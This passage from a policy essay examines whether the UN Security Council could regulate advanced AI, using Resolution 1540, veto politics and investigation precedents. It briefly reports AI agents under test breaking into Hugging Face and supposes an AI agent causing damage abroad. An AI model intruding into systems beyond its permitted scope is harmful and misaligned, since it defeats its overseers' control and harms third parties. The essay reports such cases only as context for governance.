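If the United States and China voted for such a resolution, it would bind them like any other state, but it would be hard to enforce against them. The committee that monitors Resolution 1540 works by consensus, and both countries sit on it. Britain assured worried governments in 2004 that "any enforcement action would require a new Council decision", which a permanent member could veto. If thieves took a dangerous model from a careless American laboratory, other members could complain about the laboratory's security but could not punish the United States for it.

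The 1540 model also does not address the work that most worries Bengio. It controls who else may get something dangerous, but places few limits on what a licensed company may build. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face. A rule against trafficking in models would not have prevented this, because nobody had stolen or sold one.

Legally, the Council could go further and order every country to stop training models above some limit. The United States and China would both have to let the resolution pass, and if they were willing to do that, they could make the same agreement directly. The Council could then extend their agreement to all other countries, so that a developer could not escape it by moving. It could also copy the reversed veto from the Iran agreement, under which penalties return automatically after a complaint unless the Council votes to stop them. The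 United States and China would welcome such a clause for other countries, but neither has given any sign that it would accept one that applied to itself.

### Fifteen countries legislating for 193

Many governments doubted in 2004 that the Council should be making general laws. India, then not a member of the Council, complained that the Council was both defining the rules on proliferation and supervising them, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Its diplomats feared that this would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Other governments would have preferred a treaty, which a country can refuse to sign. Pakistan worried that a Chapter VII resolution might be used as an excuse for force.

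The best reply is that treaties take years and some threats need a faster response. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 also made an unusual effort to win consent. They held an open meeting at which more than 30 non-members spoke, extended the monitoring committee's term from six months to two years, and told Pakistan that the text did not authorise force. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously. But Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that very few changes followed the open meeting and that the real bargaining took place in private. They propose a practical test of whether states continue to accept such resolutions as binding and carry them out. By that test, 1540 has done moderately well, since nearly every government has reported at least once and the Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

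An AI resolution would start with less support than the 2004 resolution did. Almost everybody then agreed that terrorists should not have nerve gas, and most countries did not want any themselves, but many countries want advanced AI. CNews reports that the Russian resolution adopted by a General Assembly committee in November called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against monopolies. Its supporters could easily see a Council order to restrict models as the kind of monopoly it warned against.

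At the Council's debate on 24 November, India's ambassador called the possible misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). India might therefore support the aim but dislike the method as much as it did in 2004. Sponsors could make the method more acceptable by letting the Assembly's scientific panel propose the capability tests and by giving the resolution an expiry date. They should also explicitly rule out force, because some strategists now openly discuss bombing data centres.

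### Evidence, investigations and statements

The Council can be useful without giving orders, for example by hearing evidence regularly, as Slovenia suggested in 2025. That December, Slovenia also initiated the four-country statement, which committed its signatories to keep following AI but took no position on how to govern it. The Stimson Center thinks this vagueness is an advantage, because members can study the risks without first settling whether the Council has jurisdiction.

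Investigations would be more valuable but also more vulnerable to a veto. After an AI agent caused damage in another country, the Council could use Chapter VI to send a technical team to establish what had happened. In 2015 it set up a similar team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal. An inquiry into an American or Chinese company could end the same way, or never begin. It would have a better chance if the company's government wanted to prove that an intrusion had been an accident and needed someone else to confirm it.

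Presidential statements are hard to negotiate even though they bind nobody. In September 2026 members were preparing their first such statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Terrorism is probably still the easiest way to get AI into an agreed text. In January 1992 a nonbinding presidential statement described the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to international peace and security. Twelve years later, the drafters of resolution 1540 built on that statement to bind every state.
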